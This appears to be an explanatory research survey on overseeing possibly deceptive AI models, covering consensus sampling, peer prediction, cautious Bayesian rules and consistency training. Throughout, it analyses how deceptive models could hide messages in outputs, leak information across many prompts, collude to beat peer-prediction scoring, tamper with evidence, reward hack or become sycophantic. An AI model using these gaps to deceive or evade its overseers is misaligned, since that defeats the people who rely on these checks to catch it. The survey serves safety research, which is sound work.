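Comparing several models can limit the harm one deceptive model does if enough of the others are safe. A method called consensus sampling puts a mathematical limit on the risk, but it may rarely produce an answer if the safe models would word their answers differently. Another method, peer prediction, rewards models for honest answers, but models that all lie in the same way can sometimes score as well as honest ones.

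### Consensus sampling

Some harmful outputs look harmless. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives the example of a picture of a horse that secretly encodes a credit card number. A model can hide such a message so well that no practical inspection of the picture would find it, but it gives that exact picture a much higher probability than other models do. The same can be true of a long program with a deliberate security flaw.

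Consensus sampling uses this difference. An overseer needs k models that can report the probability of any output, and has to assume that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to this output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k.
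4. If the output is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If all three give an output the same probability, the system always accepts it. If two give it 0.1% and the third gives it 50%, the two lowest probabilities average 0.1% and all three average 16.7%, so the system accepts the output only 0.6% of the time.

A model's risk is the chance that it produces an unsafe output for the prompt. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of consensus sampling is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If two of three models each have a risk of 0.1% and the third has a risk of 50%, picking a model at random gives a risk of about 17%. With s = 2 and R = 10, consensus sampling has a risk of at most 10 × 0.1%, or 1%.

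The proof starts with the chance that a round draws a particular output, which is the average of the probabilities that all k models give it. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance gives the chance that the round returns the output. The first average cancels, leaving the average of the s lowest probabilities, which can't exceed the average probability that the s safest models give the output. In the example, adding this up over all unsafe outputs gives each round at most a 0.1% chance of returning an unsafe one, so the chance over ten rounds is at most 1%.

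A deceptive model gains little by giving a harmful output a high probability, because that probability won't be among the s lowest. The proof works for any definition of "unsafe", so the overseer doesn't have to list possible harms in advance.

Kalai and colleagues ran a small test of consensus sampling with 30 prompts and the image model Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the model, and the third hid a 20-digit number in every picture. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to 0% with four. This was an easy case, because the two safe sources were the same model and so assigned the same probability to every picture.

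### The price of low overlap

Each round produces an accepted output with probability Z, which depends on how much the models' probabilities overlap. Z is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to that output. The chance of abstaining after R rounds is (1 − Z)^R.

The theorem counts an abstention as safe, so an overseer also needs to know the risk among the answers that the system does give. This is at most the average risk of the s safest models divided by Z. For the example with R = 10:

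| Overlap Z | Chance of abstaining | Highest possible risk per prompt | Highest possible risk per answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 0.8% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 1.0% | 10% |

The risk per prompt never exceeds the guaranteed 1%, but when overlap is low, this is partly because the system seldom answers. Someone who resubmitted a prompt until the system answered would face the risk in the last column.

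Safe language models may overlap very little, because there are many good ways to write the same answer. Consensus sampling builds on a method for preventing copyright infringement, which Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) describe in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. They trained two models on separate halves of a text collection and combined them by taking the lower of their probabilities for each token. If a copyrighted work appears in only one half, the other model is very unlikely to reproduce it.

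Their results imply an overlap of about 85% per token for two models with 350 million parameters and 70% for two with 125 million. If the larger pair's overlap shrank at that rate with every token, it would be about 4% for a 20-token answer and one in seven million for a 100-token answer. This is a rough calculation. Kalai and colleagues suggest that overlap might shrink more slowly because a good model keeps to the conventions already used in a text. But the two models had the same design and training method, and models from different developers could overlap less.

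Low overlap is a particular problem in long outputs, where secret messages and planted security flaws are easiest to hide. Raising R doesn't solve it, since the limit on risk rises in proportion. A cleverer rule for accepting outputs can't solve it either, because Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any given set of models, no other rule can abstain less often without a higher worst-case risk.

The guarantee also applies to one prompt at a time. With R = 10, a deceptive model can leak at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits of information through each response. The 20-digit number takes 67 bits, so the theorem doesn't rule out leaking all of it over 20 prompts. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) makes the same point about the copyright method, whose guarantee doesn't protect against someone who uses many prompts.

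### A version that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes "reliable consensus sampling", which always gives an answer. If all R rounds fail, it takes the few rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models assigned to it, then returns the output with the largest total. With three models and s = 2, the total is the highest probability from any one model, so this step can favour an output to which only one model assigns a high probability.

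The new limit on risk is the old limit plus (1 − Z)^R times the chance that the fallback output is unsafe. At Z = 0.5, this adds at most 0.1 percentage points. At Z = 0.05, the system uses the fallback 60% of the time, and the theorem does not limit how often the fallback is unsafe.

The paper reports that the new method raised the "safe rate" fivefold in simulations. This rate is the share of requests that ended with an answer from a safe model, so it counts abstentions as failures. The share of answers from unsafe models follows by subtraction:

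| Simulation | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Original | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Unsafe minority | New | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Colluding unsafe models | Original | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Colluding unsafe models | New | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The new method gave far more answers from safe models than the original method did, and a larger share of its answers came from them. But it roughly doubled the share of requests that ended with an answer from an unsafe model. An overseer who can send unanswered requests to a person would probably prefer the original method. These figures show only where answers came from, and an unsafe model can give a harmless answer.

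### Peer prediction

Consensus sampling filters models' outputs without changing the models. Peer prediction is meant to give honest answers higher scores, so that models trained on those scores become more honest. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts the method from research on getting honest answers from people when nobody can check the answers.

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read, called the source, earns:

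score = ln P(other's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(other's answer)

If reading the source's answer raises the expert's estimate of the probability of another participant's answer from 20% to 60%, the source gains ln 3, or 1.10. If the estimate falls to 10%, the source loses 0.69. Every participant takes a turn as the source for every other, and the scores add up over all pairs and experts. Nobody has to know the right answer, and the expert can be much weaker than the participants because it only has to estimate how well one answer predicts another.

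The score is meant to reward more than similarity. A well-informed answer is more helpful for predicting a mistaken one than the other way around, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

The honesty theorem assumes that all participants and experts agree on how likely each combination of honest answers is. It also assumes that participants try to maximise their scores and that experts earn rewards for accurate predictions. Under these assumptions, everyone being honest is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, so nobody can expect to gain by being the only dishonest one. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score.

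Real models won't agree so exactly. Qiu and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, in which each model's beliefs are an independent draw from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts. For example, suppose there are four possible answers, and neither a difference in beliefs nor another participant's answer changes any probability by more than a factor of 2.7. By their formula, an overseer would need about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts to be 95% sure that no one can gain more than 0.1 by lying. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

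### Do weak experts resist deception better?

Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

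Another experiment compared honest and deceptive versions of models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Peer prediction distinguished the two better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were over 100 times larger. Ordinary AI judges, by contrast, did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The trend also held for a model that had not been instructed to deceive but had learned from training on human feedback to mislead people.

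Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out much of the case alone, so a witness makes little difference. Honest testimony helps a weak juror more, and false testimony does more harm, because that juror has to rely on the witness.

The trend is not entirely regular. In one test, an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same questions:

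| Expert | Questions on which the honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|
| SmolLM 360M | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% |

The three smallest experts did best, but the 3-billion-parameter expert did worse than chance. An overseer should therefore test an expert on questions with known answers before relying on it.

Results also varied by subject. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' beliefs differ less in science and mathematics, which would bring those subjects closer to the theorem's assumptions. There is little evidence that the method works on questions of value, where beliefs may differ more.

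### Coordinated lies and shared mistakes

The honesty theorem protects against a participant that lies alone. Suppose two models answer a yes-or-no question, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and their honest answers match 80% of the time. The expert knows this and expects both to be honest. A match then scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, and a mismatch scores ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. The average scores are:

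| What the two models do | Average score for each |
|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.19 |
| One gives the opposite of its honest answer | −0.64 |
| Both give the opposite | 0.19 |
| Both always say "yes" | 0.47 |

Two models that both reverse their answers score as well as two honest ones, because their answers match just as often. If both always say "yes", they score even higher. The theorem rules out the higher score from always saying "yes" only because it assumes that the expert learns from what the participants do. Such an expert would come to expect "yes" every time, and the score for saying it would drop to zero. Qiu and colleagues didn't train their experts this way.

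The researchers' own test with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B also shows the problem. With Mistral 7B as the expert, deceptive copies scored worse than honest ones when only one copy was deceptive, but better when two or three were. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies still scored better when two copies were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. They describe protection against collusion as an open problem. Like repeated samples from one model, models with the same training might also tell the same lie without communicating.

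Shared mistakes are a separate problem, because the theorem guarantees only that models will report what they believe. If several models have learned the same misconception, each model's answer helps the expert predict the others' answers, so the scores can reward the mistake. Training on overlapping data also violates the second theorem's assumption that the models' beliefs are independent draws.

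### Asking for help when plausible models disagree

A different line of research compares hypotheses instead of separately trained models. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a system that learns to act like a person and asks that person for help when it is unsure. It starts with a large set of possible models of the person's behaviour. Each has a weight, which rises or falls according to how well the model predicts what the person does. At each step, the system:

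1. Ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
2. Gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
3. Uses whatever probability is left over to ask the person to choose.

Suppose α is 0.2 and three models have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. The system keeps the second model because its weight is a third of the first two models' combined weight, which is above α. It drops the third because its weight is a tenth of all three models' combined weight, which is below α. If the first model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the second gives them 40% and 60%, the system uses the lower probability for each action, so it takes the first action 40% of the time and the second 30% of the time. It asks for help the remaining 30% of the time, and would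 never ask if the two models gave the same probabilities.

Consensus sampling with s = 1 also uses the lowest probability that any model assigns. In both methods, an action will rarely happen if one credible model assigns it a very low probability.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the system asks for help less often over time, and that events the person would be very unlikely to cause remain unlikely when the system acts. In a simulation, the system learned to recommend restaurants to a travel agency's clients. It started with about half a million possible models of the agent it was imitating, and asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, roughly 4% of the occasions when a client needed a recommendation. No client left because of bad recommendations in any of the 20 runs.

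This is much better than the theorem guarantees. With the α used in the simulation, the theorem's limit on the number of requests for help has more than 50 digits, so it doesn't help predict how often a real system would make them.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the same caution to blocking dangerous actions. They imagine a committee whose members have different theories of the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which. The committee can act on the highest estimate of harm from any member whose theory is still plausible, because a majority vote fails if the member who is right is in the minority.

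Suppose four equally plausible theories put the chance of harm from an action at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 30%. A system that blocks actions above 10% would allow this one if it used the average, 7.6%, but would block it if it used the highest estimate. Bengio and colleagues prove that, for a small enough α, the highest estimate among the plausible theories is very likely to be at least as high as the true chance of harm.

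The drawback is again that the system can refuse too much. They tested the rule in a game with ten actions, in which an action that earned too large a reward caused an explosion and ended the game. With a very small α, the system rejected almost every action, so it rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and often caused an explosion. With values in between, it performed about as well as a system that used the average, sometimes slightly better or worse.

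The cautious rule may be more useful against an AI system that tampers with the evidence. The theories "harm occurred" and "the records show harm" make the same predictions when the records are accurate, so no amount of past data can show which is right. A system that keeps both theories can block an action that would falsify the records, provided that tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

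### How many members have to be honest?

All these methods need enough honest or correct members, and the members' outputs alone can't show whether there are enough. Consensus sampling needs at least s safe models. Suppose a second model in the earlier example also has a risk of 50%. The two safest models then have an average risk of about 25%, and multiplying by ten gives a limit of 250%, which guarantees nothing. The overseer could bring the limit back to 1% by setting s to 1, but then any one model could make the system abstain by giving almost no probability to the others' outputs.

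The Bayesian methods need only one correct hypothesis, and it can be in the minority, but it has to be in the set from the start with enough weight. Cohen and colleagues concede that no computer model of a person will be exactly right. If a neural network proposes the hypotheses, they may all be wrong about the same cases.

An overseer's chance of having enough honest models depends partly on whether the models become deceptive independently. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of being deceptive. If these chances are independent, a group of three has a 2.8% chance of lacking an honest majority, and a group of five has a 0.9% chance. If the models are either all honest or all deceptive, the chance is 10% for a group of any size.

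The correlated errors of frontier models, described earlier, are a reason to doubt that the models are independent, although this evidence concerns mistakes and may not apply to deception. Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to work better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. This is because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, while some jailbreaks already work on many models at once.

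Choosing very different models makes shared failures less likely, but it also reduces the overlap that consensus sampling needs to answer. This is less of a problem for short answers, because even very different models can overlap a great deal on a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest that large models could give brief hints to a small model, which would write the final text and be less likely to hide anything in it. They have not yet tested this.

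## What happens to the signal when models are trained to agree with themselves?

Training a model to agree with itself can make it more accurate, but agreement among its answers may then be weaker evidence that they are right. Ordinary post-training may already narrow a model's answers as a side effect. Consistency training is designed to narrow them, either by rewarding the model for giving the same answer across samples or wordings, or by training it on its own most consistent answers.

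Developers like the approach because it needs no labels. Correct answers are expensive to write and check, and for problems that nobody can solve yet this is impossible, but a model can always generate more of its own answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, points out that the developers of Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 already train models on selected samples of their own output.

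### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses self-consistency as a reward. The model writes 64 answers to each problem, and the most common one becomes the label. Training rewards answers that match this label. The researchers trained on the test questions, but without the correct answers.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. After training, its single answers were right more often than a vote of 64 answers had been before, so it had learned more than to repeat its original votes. Across six models, gains on the AIME ranged from 5 to 27 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, results ranged from a 1-point loss to a 5-point gain.

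Most of the rewards can be correct even when the majority answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer is 7, and ten samples give 12 three times, 7 once and six other numbers. Training wrongly rewards the three 12s and not the 7, but it correctly gives nothing to the other six. Early in training on the AIME, the majority answer was right on only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct because the model's wrong answers were scattered.

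If the answer had been 12 in eight samples and 7 in two, all ten rewards would have been wrong. The method therefore depends on wrong answers differing from one another, just as the oversight signal does. Multiple-choice questions allow fewer distinct wrong answers, which may be one reason for the small gains on GPQA Diamond.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, add a second explanation. The model uses the same weights for every problem, and each training step combines the rewards from many problems. In their measurements, a problem's own rewards accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong rewards matter mainly if they push the weights in the same direction across many problems.

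To test this, they reversed some correct rewards and compared the direction of the resulting update with that of the correct update. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and a negative score means partly opposite directions. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the score at about 1. Reversing about the same number by a shared rule, which selected the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, lowered it to 0.29, and reversing 31% this way lowered it to −0.13. Wilson and colleagues expect majority rewards to do worst on widely shared misconceptions, although they tested only mathematics.

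### How accuracy can rise while agreement loses value

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows mathematically that continuing to reward a model's most common answer to a question drives the probability of that answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ways a majority vote can go wrong. The model's most likely answer may be false, or a small set of samples may happen to produce a different answer most often. Drawing more samples fixes only the second problem.

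Training a model to agree with itself could remove the disagreement an overseer relies on. The imaginary model from earlier consistently answered 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and 50 incorrectly, and guessed evenly among five options on the other 150. Suppose training continues until the model always repeats itself. If chance decides which guess becomes fixed, about 30 of the 150 will be right. If the model also learns some of the answers, the number might be 90.

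| | Before training | Guesses fixed by chance | 90 guesses become right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 83% | 83% | 89% |
| Accuracy when five samples agree | 94.1% | 83% | 89% |
| Questions on which five samples disagree | About 150 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the model is better than before, but an overseer who trusts unanimous answers accepts 110 errors instead of about 50. Every question now has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

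Real training may stop well short of this, and Wilson and colleagues' results show an intermediate stage. After 20 steps of training Qwen3-4B on majority rewards, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 24 percentage points, but the accuracy of a 64-answer vote had risen by only 3. Most of the single-answer gain therefore narrowed the gap with the vote. Training on correct labels raised single-answer accuracy by 26 points and vote accuracy by 10.

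### Collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority rewards for longer. At first the model improved about as fast as it did with correct labels, and at its peak it was roughly twice as accurate as the original model on three held-out tests. But on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 hard problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training on correct labels kept improving the model.

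The majority reward jumped at about the time accuracy collapsed. The model had started to write near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which earns a perfect reward because all the samples match. This resembles the over-optimisation of reward models, except that here the model exploits agreement among its own samples.

Other studies also found collapse. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model except one specialised in mathematics eventually failed when trained on its own votes or confidence. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that a collapsed model's reasoning stayed largely structured, but the model inserted a wrong but consistent answer at the end.

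An overseer could easily notice a model that gives the same answer to every question, but it would be harder to notice one that gives a different fixed answer to each question. Shafayat and colleagues saw the second pattern when they trained on the test questions, as Zuo and colleagues had done. The model settled on one answer for each of nearly all the questions, while its accuracy stayed high for the AIME, a test on which Zuo and colleagues' version of the same model reached 40%. If the two results are comparable, most of those nearly unanimous answers were wrong.

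Three changes delayed or prevented collapse. Developers can stop training when accuracy falls on a small set of labelled problems, and 1% of DAPO was enough. They can take the votes once, from the original model, so that the model being trained can't change its own targets. Or they can train only on the easiest third of the problems, judged by how strongly the original model agrees with itself. Checking answers with outside tools before rewarding them can also help. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach and describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes with each round of training.

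### The same answer with and without a misleading cue

Consistency training can also target a particular weakness. Models tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, wrote each question in two forms, a clean one and a "wrapped" one with an irrelevant cue, such as the user saying they like a wrong option. They compared two methods:

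- Bias-augmented consistency training records the model's response to the clean prompt, then trains the model to give the same response to the wrapped one.
- Activation consistency training instead makes the model's internal activations on the wrapped prompt match those on the clean prompt, over the final stretch of text that the two share.

Before training any models, they tested the second idea by copying activations from clean prompts into Gemma 2 2B as it read wrapped ones. The share of answers that avoided sycophancy rose from 49% to 86%. Both training methods reduced sycophancy about equally well in models up to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the first made them more resistant to jailbreaks than the second did.

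*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) improved on the first method. At each training step, the model writes its own answer to the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy that sees the clean prompt scores each token. Averaged over three models, this cut the rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for the first method.

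These improvements depend on the clean answer being good. Irpan and colleagues say the training strengthens existing good behaviour and doesn't teach new behaviour. If a model's clean answer is wrong, the training teaches it to give the same wrong answer to the wrapped prompt.

Earlier results on moral questions suggested that an overseer does better to spread samples over several wordings of a question than to repeat one. But once a model has been trained to answer consistently across a certain kind of rewording, its agreement across such rewordings partly reflects that training. The overseer would learn more from changes that the developers did not use in training.

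### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for agreement across different questions instead of across samples. Their method labels a set of claims as true or false so that the labels fit together:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most likely after reading the other labelled claims.
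3. Fix any contradictions. For example, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be true.
4. Keep the new label if it improves the overall score. Early in the search, sometimes keep it even if it doesn't.

The score is α × Σ log P(label given all the other labels) − number of contradictions, where α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, labeling every claim true would score well, because those labels are easy to predict from each other.

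Models trained on these labels were 77.0% accurate at judging maths solutions, compared with 78.1% for models trained on correct labels. On TruthfulQA's common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. At judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, models trained with the method were 68.0% accurate, compared with 65.5% for models trained on human labels. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

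The method finds only concepts already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

A later critique, *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026), reports several of the same problems. Showing a model a few examples with random labels recovered 53–93% of the benefit of showing it many correctly labelled ones. In the TruthfulQA experiment, the rule for contradictions used the correct labels to decide which answers had to match, so those labels leaked into the result. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the original code on the helpfulness task, the accuracy of the labels reached about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They also tried simpler label-free methods on about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000. Correct labels then gave an extra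 10 points of accuracy, but the label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some runs collapsed to 50–55%.

Labels can also be consistent with each other because they track something other than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, asked models to sort politicians' statements by accuracy, but most label-free methods sorted them by political leaning. On a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgments, the methods gave about as much confidence to the value judgments as to the maths. An overseer who used that confidence to find questions without a settled answer would miss most of them.

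### Which faults survive

Africa and Mani tested whether consistency training also makes a model's faults more consistent. They started with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and trained them to have one of four faults, producing 108 model organisms:

- Reward hacking, such as writing code that contains the answers to the tests.
- Emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice.
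- Reliance on a misleading clue, such as guessing a restaurant's rating from whether a review mentions the ambience.
- Sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.

They then applied seven methods, two of them from Irpan and colleagues. In the other five, the model wrote new training examples by choosing its most confident answer, choosing among answers generated in different ways, keeping answers that matched across formats, revising a draft, or scoring its own answer. They compared how often each fault occurred before and after training, over 602 runs.

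| Fault | Runs in which the fault became rarer, all methods | Average change, activation consistency training | Average change, bias-augmented consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55 points | −49 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17 points | −18 points |
| Misleading clue | 50% | +10 points | −13 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +19 points | +10 points |

The effects varied widely between runs, so their direction is more reliable than their averages. The sycophancy result seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, but their models usually gave good answers to clean prompts, whereas Africa and Mani's models often gave sycophantic answers even before this training. In the comparison of Llama models, sycophancy rose by 20 points in the base versions and hardly changed in those already trained on human feedback.

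Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy grows because it is a stable behavior, while reward hacking takes many forms. As evidence, they compared training examples written by an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model. The two models' examples differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, and the sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise.

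If this is right, sampling would become less useful for oversight, because training would first remove the faults that vary between samples, which are the easiest to find by sampling. The remaining faults would be the ones that repeated samples miss. Africa and Mani expect deceptive scheming to be a stable fault as well, but they didn't test this.

### Selection or relabelling?

Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers can make a fault more common, but only if higher-scoring answers are more often faulty. Africa and Mani prove that if the chance of a fault never falls as the score rises, selection can't make the fault rarer, and neither can choosing from more candidates. If that chance never rises with the score, the reverse holds.

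Suppose half of a model's answers score high, and 60% of those are sycophantic, compared with 20% of the low-scoring half. A random answer is then sycophantic 40% of the time. The higher-scoring of two random answers comes from the high-scoring half 75% of the time, so it is sycophantic 50% of the time. With four candidates, the top-scoring answer is sycophantic 57.5% of the time. If both halves were sycophantic 40% of the time, selecting by score would not change the rate of sycophancy.

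In most of the experiments, η was nearly flat. In one case of reward hacking, the rate of faulty answers stayed between 47% and 56% across all tenths of the answers, ranked by score. Yet training changed the models' behaviour, so selection can't explain most of the effect. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking by 22 and 17 points even when the model wrote only one answer per prompt, which left nothing to select from.

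Africa and Mani conclude that most of the change comes from relabelling, the step in which the model writes new examples and then trains on them. These examples can differ from the model's usual output even if no one selects among them. Training on only the most likely answer to each prompt reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%.

Sycophancy, by contrast, fell by 0.7 points with this simple training, but rose by 4.2 points when the model chose its most confident answer and by 7.8 points when it revised a draft. Selection and revision may therefore matter more for sycophancy, although the evidence is weaker. Choosing answers with a separate reward model produced the same overall pattern, so the changes are not unique to training for agreement.

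### Has the detector become weaker?

None of these studies measured how well disagreement detects errors both before and after consistency training. They show that the training changes accuracy, agreement and the frequency of faults. The claim that it also makes disagreement worse at detecting errors is an inference, and the evidence for it is stronger for majority rewards than for the other methods.

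Wilson and colleagues come closest to a direct measurement. Their average majority reward is the share of samples that match the most common answer, so it measures the model's average self-consistency. On the training problems, it exceeded accuracy by 9 percentage points at the start and by 15 points after training on majority rewards. When the model was trained on correct labels instead, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points. Majority rewards therefore made the model more overconfident. But if self-consistency rose by the same amount on every question, its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones wouldn't change.

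Researchers could test this by sampling a model before training and at several points during it, using the same number of samples, the same temperature, and questions held out of training. Across these points, they would compare the AUROC of semantic entropy, the share of wrong answers that are unanimous, and the accuracy of unanimous answers. A second copy trained on correct labels would show how much of any change comes from the model having fewer and harder errors left.

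For faults such as sycophancy, researchers would also need to run each prompt repeatedly because, as with agents' false reports, an average rate doesn't show whether runs of the same prompt agree. If sycophancy rises from 50% to 70% on every prompt, at least one of ten runs will still differ from the others 97% of the time, but if the model is always sycophantic on 70% of prompts and never on the rest, runs of the same prompt will never differ. Africa and Mani's averages fit either case.
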